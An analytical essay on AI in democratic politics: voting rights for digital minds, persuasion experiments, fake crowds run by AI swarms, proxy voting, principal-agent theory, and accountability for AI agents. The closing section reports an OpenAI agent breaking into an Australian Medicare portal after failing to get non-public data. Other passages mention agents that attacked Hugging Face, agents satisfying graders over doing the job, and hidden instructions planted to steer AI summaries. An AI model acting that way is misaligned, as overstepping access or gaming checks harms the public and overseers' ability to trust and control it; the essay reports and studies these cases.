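In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any chosen cause, democracies will have to modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the production of such minds. They had earlier compared this to a world where people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments there would surely step in, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child or by issuing a limited number of permits.

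Their 2020 paper also lists ways digital minds might have stronger claims on resources than people do, such as living more cheaply or enjoying life more intensely. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that this list conflates individuals with stronger claims and groups that are merely larger. The distinction matters for voting because each voter gets one vote regardless of how much they stand to gain, even a mind that enjoyed life a thousand times more than any human.

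Digital voters could gain power over people simply by outnumbering them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital supermajority would be entitled, on democratic principles, to control welfare payments and property law. If everyone received the same basic income, rapid copying of digital minds could push it down toward what one of them needs to keep running, which is probably less than a person needs for food.

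Permits for copying would create a different problem, because whoever issued them would also be choosing future voters. A ruling party that gave permits only to its friends could come close to selecting its own electorate. Bostrom and Shulman also mention limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would reduce the incentive to make them, but it would punish the copies for their makers' offence, as inheritance law once penalized children born outside marriage.

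Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to protect people's rights and property. These minds might protect people better than a written constitution could. But if their makers had settled in advance how they would vote, the result would be known before the votes were counted. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with engineering consent, and note that people would probably object to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties.

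The online critique *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* finds Bostrom and Shulman's whole approach too conservative, comparing it to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic categories no longer apply. The criticism is fair on voting, since shared votes and copying permits are ways to keep counting individuals when it is no longer clear what an individual is.

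### Subjects without a vote

For now there is a strong case for denying AI systems the vote, whether or not they feel anything. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voters, arguing that the very poor had no will of their own because richer people could tell them how to vote. The secret ballot later solved much of that problem, but it wouldn't do so for AI systems, because a developer that can train a system's opinions can control its vote without seeing the ballot.

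A state can protect interests without giving out votes. Companies obey the law and pay taxes but can't vote in national elections, and children have guardians and courts. A legislature could likewise forbid cruelty to systems that might be sentient, require a good reason for deleting one, and appoint an official to speak for them. (An AI agent that casts a citizen's vote for her raises a separate question, since the vote is still hers.)

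But people who speak for those without votes have a poor record. James Mill argued in 1820 that most women needed no vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included their own. His son John Stuart Mill replied in 1861 that those in power easily overlook the interests of people who have no vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar argument about Emma, an imagined emulation of a human brain that a company trains and puts on the market. A welfare officer inside the company may be necessary to avoid wronging her but is far from sufficient, because she also lives under laws and institutions that the company doesn't control, and customers may use her in countries where nobody represents her.

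The comparisons with companies and children are also weaker than they look, because a company's human members can usually vote somewhere, and children usually can once they grow up. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that a state can't keep guest workers under its laws indefinitely without offering them citizenship, because doing so would make its citizens tyrants. An AI system could be in a worse position than a guest worker, who may be able to go home. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar appeal to Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, under which people may propose terms only if others could reasonably accept those terms as free equals, without being under pressure from a weaker position.

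These replies support including an AI system only if it can be wronged, and nobody has shown that any system can be. If one could be, the reasons for excluding it would justify less than they seem to. Its developer's control over its opinions and the danger of copying would be reasons to end that control before it voted and to limit copying.

Wrongly excluding an AI system would still be easier to correct than wrongly admitting one. A town can later admit a system it excluded, but it may be unable to remove fifty copies it wrongly admitted, because they can vote on the proposal. If the 480 people sided with the copies, a motion to expel them would fail by 530 to 520. But Swiss men could have given much the same reason for denying women the vote in 1959, and women, who had no vote on the question, had to wait another twelve years.

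## Public opinion when machines join the debate

AI systems can take part in politics even if they can't vote. Companies and foreign governments can't vote either, but they try to influence voters, and software can now do the same by talking to voters directly. Philosophers who wrote about public debate mostly assumed that the speakers would be people.

### What public debate is for

John Stuart Mill defended free discussion mainly for what it does for listeners. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct a mistake, while people who silence a false one forget why their own view is right. He thought people must hear the other side's arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not only from their own teachers.

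The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a law is legitimate only if citizens could accept it after a debate that is open to everyone and in which only the "unforced force of the better argument" decides the outcome. In his view, a speaker who makes a claim implies that she means it and commits to defending it if challenged.

Debate also shows people, including politicians, what their fellow citizens think. Voters often reconsider a view when they find that almost nobody shares it.

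AI systems can affect debate by persuading people, by making a few speakers look like thousands, and by summarising what others have said.

### More claims per minute

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

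Giving the model personal information added less than half a point to its effect on opinion on average, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling it to use facts and evidence mattered more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The best combination of methods is estimated to move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of the model's factual claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

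Persuasive AI may also be hard to contain. The researchers took a small, freely available model and added a second program that picked the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, including four world champions in debating. The 6,923 listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

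| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching slightly narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI system that had beaten them. It let them practise against the system and see what it would have said in their place.

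Speed explains much of the rest of the AI systems' advantage. They answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters and made far fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

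The number of claims a partner made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners could barely tell when a partner was wrong. Habermas would hardly call this the force of the better argument. Still, someone who hears 37 claims, most of them true, may come away better informed. The AI systems fail Mill's condition because they defended whatever side the researchers gave them, though competitive debaters do the same.

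### What paid attention can't show

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI had also raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional canvassers did, but a few months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

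These experiments guaranteed people's attention, which campaigns struggle to get. The researchers paid people to take part, and nobody from the other side interrupted. The experiments also measured agreement on a scale rather than votes. If a campaign got 2 percent of the electorate to have such a conversation on the day before an election, average opinion would move by 0.02 × 12.9, or about a quarter of a point out of 100. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, it would move by about 0.04 points. The larger shift might decide a very close election, but only if a new opinion about one policy changed how people voted.

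Getting people to act may also take different methods from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions, but that fact-heavy conversations, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at getting signatures.

Getting people's attention is less of a problem for the chatbots they already use. Hundreds of millions of people consult one every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay them to read the answer. The effect of one conversation may fade, but nobody yet knows the effect of a hundred. If general-purpose assistants influence public opinion more than campaign bots do, much of that influence will belong to the companies that decide which positions their assistants will argue for.

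### Faking a crowd

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how groups of AI agents could convince people that everyone else holds a view, even if the agents can't persuade them of the view itself. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal while varying what they say, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

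An operator might place some AI agents in a gardening group and others in a veterans' forum, where they would spend months chatting about roses or pensions. When a vote approached, all of them would express the same view in the language of their own group and like one another's posts. Members would see what looked like independent agreement among people who normally have little in common. Because these agents write their own posts, they are harder to catch than older networks of fake accounts, which copied and pasted the same messages and which investigators could find by looking for accounts that behaved alike.

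A result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 shows why independence matters. Suppose 101 residents each have a 55 percent chance of being right about whether a flood barrier will work, and they judge independently. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If ten fake residents who all support the wrong answer join them, the majority of the 111 will be right only about half the time, even though no real resident has changed her mind. If some residents then copy what seems to be the popular view, the outcome will be worse.

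Influence operations run by fully autonomous AI swarms are so far mostly a prediction. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) reported no clear evidence of them at scale and predicted that operations run by people working with AI would come first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July showed that hundreds of agents can divide up work without a person arranging it, but they weren't trying to win over voters.

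### Fake voters in the 2026 midterms

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts about six campaigns in five states in the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, about one post in nine showed signs of coming from a fake or coordinated account. One account in Kansas had published nearly 11,000 posts since April. But real users received 99.8 percent of the views on X, and there was no evidence that the fake accounts had changed any votes. Cyabra also said that people were running some of the fake accounts manually.

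These figures can be too low or too high. A company can only count the fakes that it recognises, so the best ones may be missing. View counts, meanwhile, can be inflated. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* describes a video with 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts, from a network that researchers link to Russia. Views are also cheap to buy. In one test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communication, paid €252 for 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments.

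It is therefore hard to know how many people saw the most successful fakes. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a fabricated video about a Senate candidate reached roughly 857,000 views in a day. Fifteen suspected bots shared it at once, but three accounts with large followings spread it only about twelve hours later. One of the three had advertised for paid partnerships. The operation seems to have depended on accounts that already had an audience, and a new swarm would have to build one first.

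Some of the fakery was domestic. Myers's *US political money funnels to Indian bots to lure voters* describes how accounts based mostly in India were paid to spread at least 36 videos of apparent voters praising a candidate in Michigan's Senate primary. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated presenters, whose posts probably cost one to three dollars each. TikTok denied that this was a covert political operation and blamed spammers who wanted clicks, which would mean that people can create a fake public without any interest in politics.

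A foreign campaign can also fail badly. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill told the Associated Press that there was "no chance" a Chinese network posing as Americans would tip the balance. He thought the network had been more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad into silence, which damages public debate without persuading anyone.

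Bots may fool politicians more easily than voters. An analysis of 900,000 tweets from Ohio's 2022 elections, reported by Donaldson (2026) in *Study*, concluded that bots influenced what the campaigns talked about more than they influenced the press or the public. Campaign staff watch social media closely to learn what voters care about. Schroeder and colleagues see a similar danger in African countries where only a minority is online. Journalists and officials could mistake a fake consensus within that minority for national opinion, and radio could then spread it to people who are offline.

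### Letting AI write the summary

AI might also help people understand what others think. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine" in *Science*. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the views they had in common, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the top-ranked draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Across the experiments, participants' views also tended to move closer together.

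The Habermas Machine still needs people to write every opinion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that interview someone once and then argue on that person's behalf with other people's agents. The researchers began with simulated people and open-ended questions, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. They then made the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

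In 5,947 of these discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if she had told her agent to write more or cooperate less. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5, and less if they were based on Mistral Large. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference, which counts against the hope that the better argument will win. In a real assembly of this kind, a citizen's influence could depend on how well she instructs her agent and which product she can afford.

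Participants might also cheat by hiding instructions to the AI in their contributions to steer the consensus it writes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies this in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### Three accurate summaries

A summary can change a decision even if every word is true. Suppose a town uses an AI agent to interview 100 residents, one by one, about what should happen to a car park.

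| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Flats | Park | Car park |
| 35 | Car park | Park | Flats |
| 25 | Park | Car park | Flats |

If the agent asks what people most want there, it can report that the largest group wants flats. If it asks whether to build flats or keep the car park, it can report that 60 of the 100 people want to keep the car park. If it asks which options people could accept, and each person names their top two, it can report that all 100 would accept a park. The council could therefore cite an accurate summary to support any of the three options.

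A system like the Habermas Machine tends to favour the park because it looks for a statement that the whole group can support. That aim is reasonable but not neutral. Some of the 40 who want flats may have nowhere to live, and "everyone accepts a park" omits this. Publishing the full rankings would help. Here they show that a majority prefers the park to either alternative, although rankings don't always produce such a winner.

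People who chair meetings have always had the power to choose the question. But at a public meeting, a resident can say that the council is asking the wrong thing, and others can hear her and join in. Residents who each talk to an AI agent alone may never learn that half the town had the same objection. The result is the council's doing if the council wrote the question, but it is partly the agent's doing if the agent chose its questions as it went along. In that case the agent is a political actor, even if it never expressed an opinion.

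### Labels and proof of personhood

The simplest remedy is to label whatever AI writes. Labels may do little to reduce persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research hasn't found labelled messages to be less persuasive. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a good argument is still good when a machine makes it. Labels would help more against fake crowds, since a councillor could leave labelled comments out of her count, but the people who run fake crowds have no reason to label them. Even ordinary campaigns often don't disclose their use of AI, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

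Readers also can't easily tell for themselves whether a post comes from a person or an AI. They used to take a quick, fitting reply as a sign that a person was there, but *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) argues that fluent AI has made this sign unreliable. Schroeder and colleagues warn that suspicion can also harm real people, because someone could discredit a human opponent by calling her a bot.

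Proof of personhood certifies people instead of marking machines. An office checks that someone is human and doesn't already have a credential, then gives her one. A website can then confirm that her credential is valid and that she hasn't used it there before, without learning her name. This helps websites count each person only once, as elections do by listing each voter once on the roll.

The credential shows that a person holds an account but not who writes the posts. Someone could let an AI system post for her, or rent her credential to a campaign. But having to rent credentials would make a fake crowd much more expensive. If each of the 17,442 comments that NATO StratCom COE bought had required a different person's credential, and each credential rented for five euros, the rentals would have cost about €87,000.

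Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but doubt that it can solve the problem alone. Millions of people have no identity papers, biometric checks threaten privacy, and thieves can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest letting verified people post without revealing who they are. This would hide a dissident's identity from other users, but she would still need a credential, and if a government issued the credentials, it could refuse her one.

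### The listener's side

Some legal scholars think free speech protection shouldn't depend on who is speaking. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read the propaganda, not on any rights of the foreign publishers. In 1978, in a case about companies that wanted to spend money on a referendum campaign, the Court held that speech can inform the public equally well whether it comes from a company or a person. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton extended this reasoning to AI in 2016, arguing that if free speech protects listeners, the speaker need not have rights or even a mind.

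Listeners' interest in hearing opposing views is a strong argument against banning AI from political debate. A voter who asks a chatbot for the best case against her own view is doing much of what Mill recommended. But the argument doesn't protect fake crowds, because listeners also have an interest in knowing how many people hold a view. A law against posing as ten thousand residents would leave every argument available to anyone who wanted to hear it.

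The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who also put listeners first, compared public debate to a town meeting. He thought everything worth saying should be said, but not everyone needed to speak. If twenty people share a view and one has presented it, the other nineteen have no right to repeat the same speech. By this standard, a thousand copies of an AI system are not entitled to a thousand turns to speak.

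However, Meiklejohn's standard would also silence many people, since most of what citizens say in politics has been said before. People want to be heard as well as informed. In another part of their study, Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of influencing a budget: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. They rated the agents as useful and fair and preferred the agents to the single system, but most liked speaking for themselves best, even though the other members of the discussion were all AI agents.

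## Delegated decisions and who answers for them

Nobody has time to weigh in on every question a government decides, so citizens choose legislators, who leave most of the work to ministers and officials. AI agents could take over tasks at any point in this chain. A citizen might have an agent vote for her, and a minister might use a thousand agents to run a department. In either case, somebody has to be able to find out what the agents did and correct any mistakes.

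### From voter to official

Economists study delegation through principal-agent theory. The principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out, so a plumber is an agent in this sense, and an AI agent can be one too. The agent may want something different from what the principal wants, and usually knows more about the work. A householder can't easily tell, for example, whether her boiler needed a new pump. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of this problem into what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss from any divergence that remains. Since watching costs money, eliminating divergence completely is rarely worth the expense.

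Political scientists describe representative democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to a government, and ministers to officials. Accountability runs the other way, with officials answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at the next election. If one link breaks, voters lose control of everything beyond it.

Legislators can't watch every official. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for people to complain. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time, but they only work if the people harmed notice. A developer who has to give up a floor will notice, but if a street gets all the new housing because nobody there files appeals, its residents probably won't, since each permit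 looks normal.

### Fukuyama on discretion

Fukuyama has long doubted that there is a formula for how much discretion an agent should have. In *State-Building* (2004), he pointed out that public bodies often have vague goals and that their results can be hard to measure. A central bank makes a few important decisions, and anyone can look up the inflation rate afterwards. In primary schools, thousands of teachers make decisions all day, and the results may take years to show. The permit office is more like the schools. An AI agent can keep a record of every permit, which no school does for every lesson, but the record doesn't show whether the permits made the city better.

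Fukuyama used to dismiss the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future. He reversed this view in his 2025 essay "Delegation and Destruction", which applies principal-agent theory to AI. On this view, even an AI that doesn't hate people is dangerous if they keep delegating larger decisions to it, because it decides faster or better, until they can no longer take those decisions back. Each step may be sensible, and competition with rivals may leave people little choice. For example, a commander whose air defences wait for human approval could lose to a rival whose defences act without it.

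His rule that more capable officials should have more discretion gives little protection here, because AI systems keep getting more capable. The rule works for central bankers partly because people know roughly what central bankers want. These officials have careers and reputations, and they trained alongside colleagues who would notice if they behaved strangely. Capability makes honest mistakes rarer, but it also makes an agent with the wrong aims more dangerous, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

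### Paying, watching and punishing

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) combines the economic theory of agency with the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The agent will soon know far more about the business than she does. She hasn't told it which methods are off limits or when to ask for her consent, and it may pass some of the work to other agents. Kolt sorts these difficulties into information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation, all of which also arise with human agents and have come before judges for centuries. But he uses agency law only to analyse the problem, since most American lawyers seem to regard a program as its user's instrument, not as an agent in the legal sense.

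Principals usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may all work badly for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at a speed and scale no human can match.

Incentives work on people because people want things outside the job, such as money for rent. A bonus would not motivate the permit agent, but its developer can reward good behaviour during training, which shapes what the agent tends to do later. This is better than a bonus in one respect, because the developer can try to give the agent the right aims, whereas a bonus pays a person to act against their own. However, the agent may learn to satisfy whoever grades it rather than do the job well, as people sometimes do under bonus schemes.

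Monitoring an AI agent is easy in principle, because its operator can record everything it does, but reading the records is harder. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents did things their users hadn't intended. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the search costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 specialised processors. AI models help with the search, so OpenAI has to trust those models too.

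Enforcement is the weakest of the three, because any penalty has to fall on a company or a person, who may then control the AI agent more carefully.

An invented example shows how much depends on monitoring. Suppose that delegating a task to an AI agent gains 10 and monitoring the agent costs 4. The agent has a 0.2 probability of diverging from its instructions and causing harm of 40, so the expected harm is 8.

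| | No monitoring | Monitoring prevents 75% of the harm | Monitoring prevents 10% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from delegating | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of monitoring | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected harm that remains | 8 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Net result | 2 | 4 | −1.2 |

In this example, delegation yields a net gain of 4 with good monitoring and a net loss of 1.2 with poor monitoring. A principal who can't monitor well would do better to delegate without monitoring, for a gain of 2, than to stop delegating. Monitoring improves the result only if it prevents more than half of the harm.

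The example also assumes that the principal suffers all the harm. If three-quarters of it falls on other people, her expected loss without monitoring is 2, and her net gain is 8. Monitoring that prevents 75 percent of the harm would reduce her net gain to 5.5, so she has no selfish reason to pay for it, even though it would increase the combined gain for her and everyone else. Kolt proposes liability rules for the people who design, operate and use AI agents, so that those who can prevent harm pay for more of it. He also wants AI agents to serve more than their users' interests, and outsiders to see more of how companies build and run them.

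AI agents also differ from people in how their failures cluster, which an average failure rate doesn't show. If 200 cities each employ a clerk, and each clerk independently has a 0.2 probability of going wrong in a given year, about 40 cities will have a problem that year and can learn from the other 160. If all 200 cities use copies of one model with a shared flaw, there could be no problems in four years out of five, on average, and 200 at once in the other. The expected harm is the same, but the second pattern may be much harder for a country to survive.

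### Sending a proxy to vote

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as her political delegate. The agent would learn her opinions, moral intuitions and views about how to spend public money. It would then read each bill and vote on it as she would, and she could step in whenever she liked. Lavi thinks this would make direct democracy possible in large societies, where nobody can keep up with all the legislation. The physicist César Hidalgo made a similar suggestion in a 2018 talk.

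A proposal in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* also involves AI proxies that represent individual citizens. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall uses the term "political superintelligence" for a future in which AI makes citizens much better at understanding politics and pursuing their interests in it. That could include proxies, but a citizen could instead use AI to prepare for a vote that she still casts herself.

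A proxy removes the legislators from the chain, but the company that supplies the proxy takes their place. Suppose the proxy casts 300 votes a year and gets a tenth of them wrong. A conscientious citizen who checks five votes at random has only a 41 percent chance of picking at least one that is wrong. To recognise the mistake, she would also have to understand those five bills, which is the work the proxy was meant to spare her.

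Random mistakes matter less than a slight bias that many proxies share. If 490 citizens favour a bill, 510 oppose it, and proxies misread 3 percent of people on each side, the mistakes nearly cancel out and the bill still fails. If they misread only opponents, about 15 votes switch sides and the bill passes by 505 to 495. No citizen could detect this bias by checking her own proxy, because 97 percent of opponents would find that theirs had voted correctly.

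Lavi addresses several objections. People who vote on everything without bearing responsibility for the results may vote on a whim or be manipulated, so she wants stricter procedures for constitutional matters. Her answer on privacy is weak. She suggests that people care less about political anonymity than they used to and may not need it once power is widely distributed, but the secret ballot also protects people from employers and relatives. A proxy that can predict someone's vote on any bill reveals far more about their politics than a marked ballot does.

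Lavi worries most that the leaders who set up the system would have to give up their own power. She replies with a version of Pascal's wager. If nobody develops the system, nobody will use it, and she believes present politics is leading somewhere terrible. This may be a reason to experiment, but it doesn't show that proxies are a better gamble than more modest reforms.

### What voting does to the voter

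A deeper objection is that using proxies treats politics as a way to add up preferences people already have, when people have no preference on most bills. If a citizen has never thought about fishing quotas, her proxy has to construct an opinion from her other views. The result might be sensible, but when the proxy can choose between several plausible opinions, its choice helps explain the vote, which makes it a political actor.

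John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that public duties such as jury service educate people by requiring them to weigh interests other than their own. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Artificial Persons*, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar extend this idea to AI agents. They argue that citizens form a shared will by dealing with one another, rather than just discovering one that already exists. Including people who have long been left out also requires both sides to take part in person. If a minority takes part only through AI proxies, other citizens never have to listen to its members.

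Lazar and Cuéllar add that people who lose a vote have little reason to accept the decision unless they can see how it came about. Counting proxies' votes would be simple, but it would be hard to see how the proxies turned millions of citizens' views into millions of votes. Publishing a model's billions of numbers wouldn't help an ordinary citizen understand that.

Defenders of proxies can fairly reply that representative democracy doesn't educate most people much either. Many citizens vote every few years and otherwise ignore politics, and a proxy that sometimes asked what they thought might involve them more. This reply is stronger for a proxy that brings questions to its owner than for one that decides without asking her, and most people will probably choose the second kind because it is more convenient.

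Bill-by-bill voting can also produce decisions that don't fit together, as happened with the three-member housing board. One majority can favour lower taxes, another better hospitals, and a third a smaller deficit. Legislators have to combine these in a budget and defend it. Millions of proxies voting on each question separately could pass all three, and no proxy would have to explain how to reconcile them.

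Lazar and Cuéllar suggest three roles for AI agents in politics that stop short of deciding for people. An agent could help someone work out what she wants and keep to it, for instance by choosing what she reads according to her own aims rather than a platform's. It could also shield her from surveillance, scams and manipulation. Finally, it could act as an advocate, for example by helping a tenants' group that can't afford lawyers respond to a 300-page planning document. Agents could also take over some of the time-consuming work of taking part in politics.

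These roles depend on agents that are loyal to the people who use them. Lazar and Cuéllar find some hope in that many companies can build capable models and that running them is getting cheaper. But they also describe how someone could befriend an AI companion and come to trust it, and another company could then buy the provider and quietly use the companion to change her views. A provider of political proxies would be an even more attractive purchase, because the buyer would also gain control of its users' votes.

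### Albania's AI minister

Governments can delegate to AI too, and the best-known case, Albania's Diella, is less dramatic than it sounded. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the country's public services website, where it helped people find and obtain official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. He said decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step.

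The president's decree was more cautious. It made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and making it work, and it gave the program no power of its own to award a contract. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants that would take notes for his party's members of parliament and advise them. So the tasks Diella clearly took on were those of a help desk, and Rama still had to answer for them.

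His case for going further has some merit. Corruption is a typical principal-agent problem, and a program has no relatives to favor when it awards a contract. But the people who write the tender criteria, supply the data or maintain the program may have relatives who bid. Bribery could move to these people, whom bidders and journalists find harder to identify than the official who used to sign the contract.

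The title "minister" also matters, because a minister is someone parliament can question and dismiss. If a tender goes wrong and Rama says that the minister decided, he is using the title to avoid accountability, even though the decree leaves him in charge.

### The perfectly obedient official

Lazar and Cuéllar share Amodei's worry about governments whose orders no longer pass through people who could object. A leader with obedient AI agents could use the whole state "like an exoskeleton".

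Principal-agent theory is limited, at least in its simplest form, because it counts every divergence from the principal's wishes as a loss. If a minister orders officials to refuse permits to opposition supporters, a clerk who ignores the order may be serving the voters, because the minister is also an agent and is betraying both them and the law. An AI agent that was perfectly loyal to the minister would carry out the order and help him betray them.

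Developers could try to build in a conscience, so that an agent refuses unlawful orders. Lazar and Cuéllar note that this has its own risks. The most obvious is that the developer would decide what counts as unlawful. A company whose agents could veto a government's orders would have a power that no voter gave it, even if it used that power well.

Lazar and Cuéllar expect much of the strain to come from problems democracies already have. They think lost jobs would help politicians who attack democratic institutions, as the loss of factory work did in parts of America. Agents could also make the largest technology companies much richer. Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had revenues of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If these companies captured a sixth of those wages, their revenue would double. They could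 also gain more control over daily life if people did nearly everything online through agents the companies own.

Lazar and Cuéllar choose not to predict whether the good effects will outweigh the bad. They think the most urgent task is to strengthen courts, parliaments, parties and public media, because AI agents will make existing weaknesses worse. This is sensible, but the countries with the weakest institutions would have the most work to do.

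### A break-in at Medicare

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how accountability works when an AI agent belongs to nobody in the chain of delegation from voters to public officials. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

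Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no sign that the model had seen patients' records. Agency staff found the email in a routine check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

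No one had raised an alarm in the 83 days before the email. Patients had lost nothing they could notice, and the agency hadn't detected the intruder. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't reported it, according to Information Age. The public therefore depended on OpenAI to disclose the breach, even though it had the most reason to keep quiet.

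Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, its staff had seen the matter as a technical one and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Treating the breach as a flaw in the portal for engineers to fix leaves out the concern of citizens that a foreign company's software had broken into a public institution and that their elected government should have known. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

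He also apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. A committee in Sydney could expect an Australian minister to attend, but it has little power to compel someone in California.

| Who | Answered for | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The breach and the late warning | The parliamentary committee | An apology, more monitoring and faster warnings |
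| Services Australia | How it handled the email | Ministers, and parliament through the tabled documents | A review of government computer security |
| The government | Laws that left reporting to the company | Parliament and the press | Plans for a regulator and compulsory reporting |
| The AI agent | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |

Calling the agent as a witness would not have helped. OpenAI could have asked another copy of the model why the agent broke in, but the copy would have had to work that out from the record, much like any other reader.

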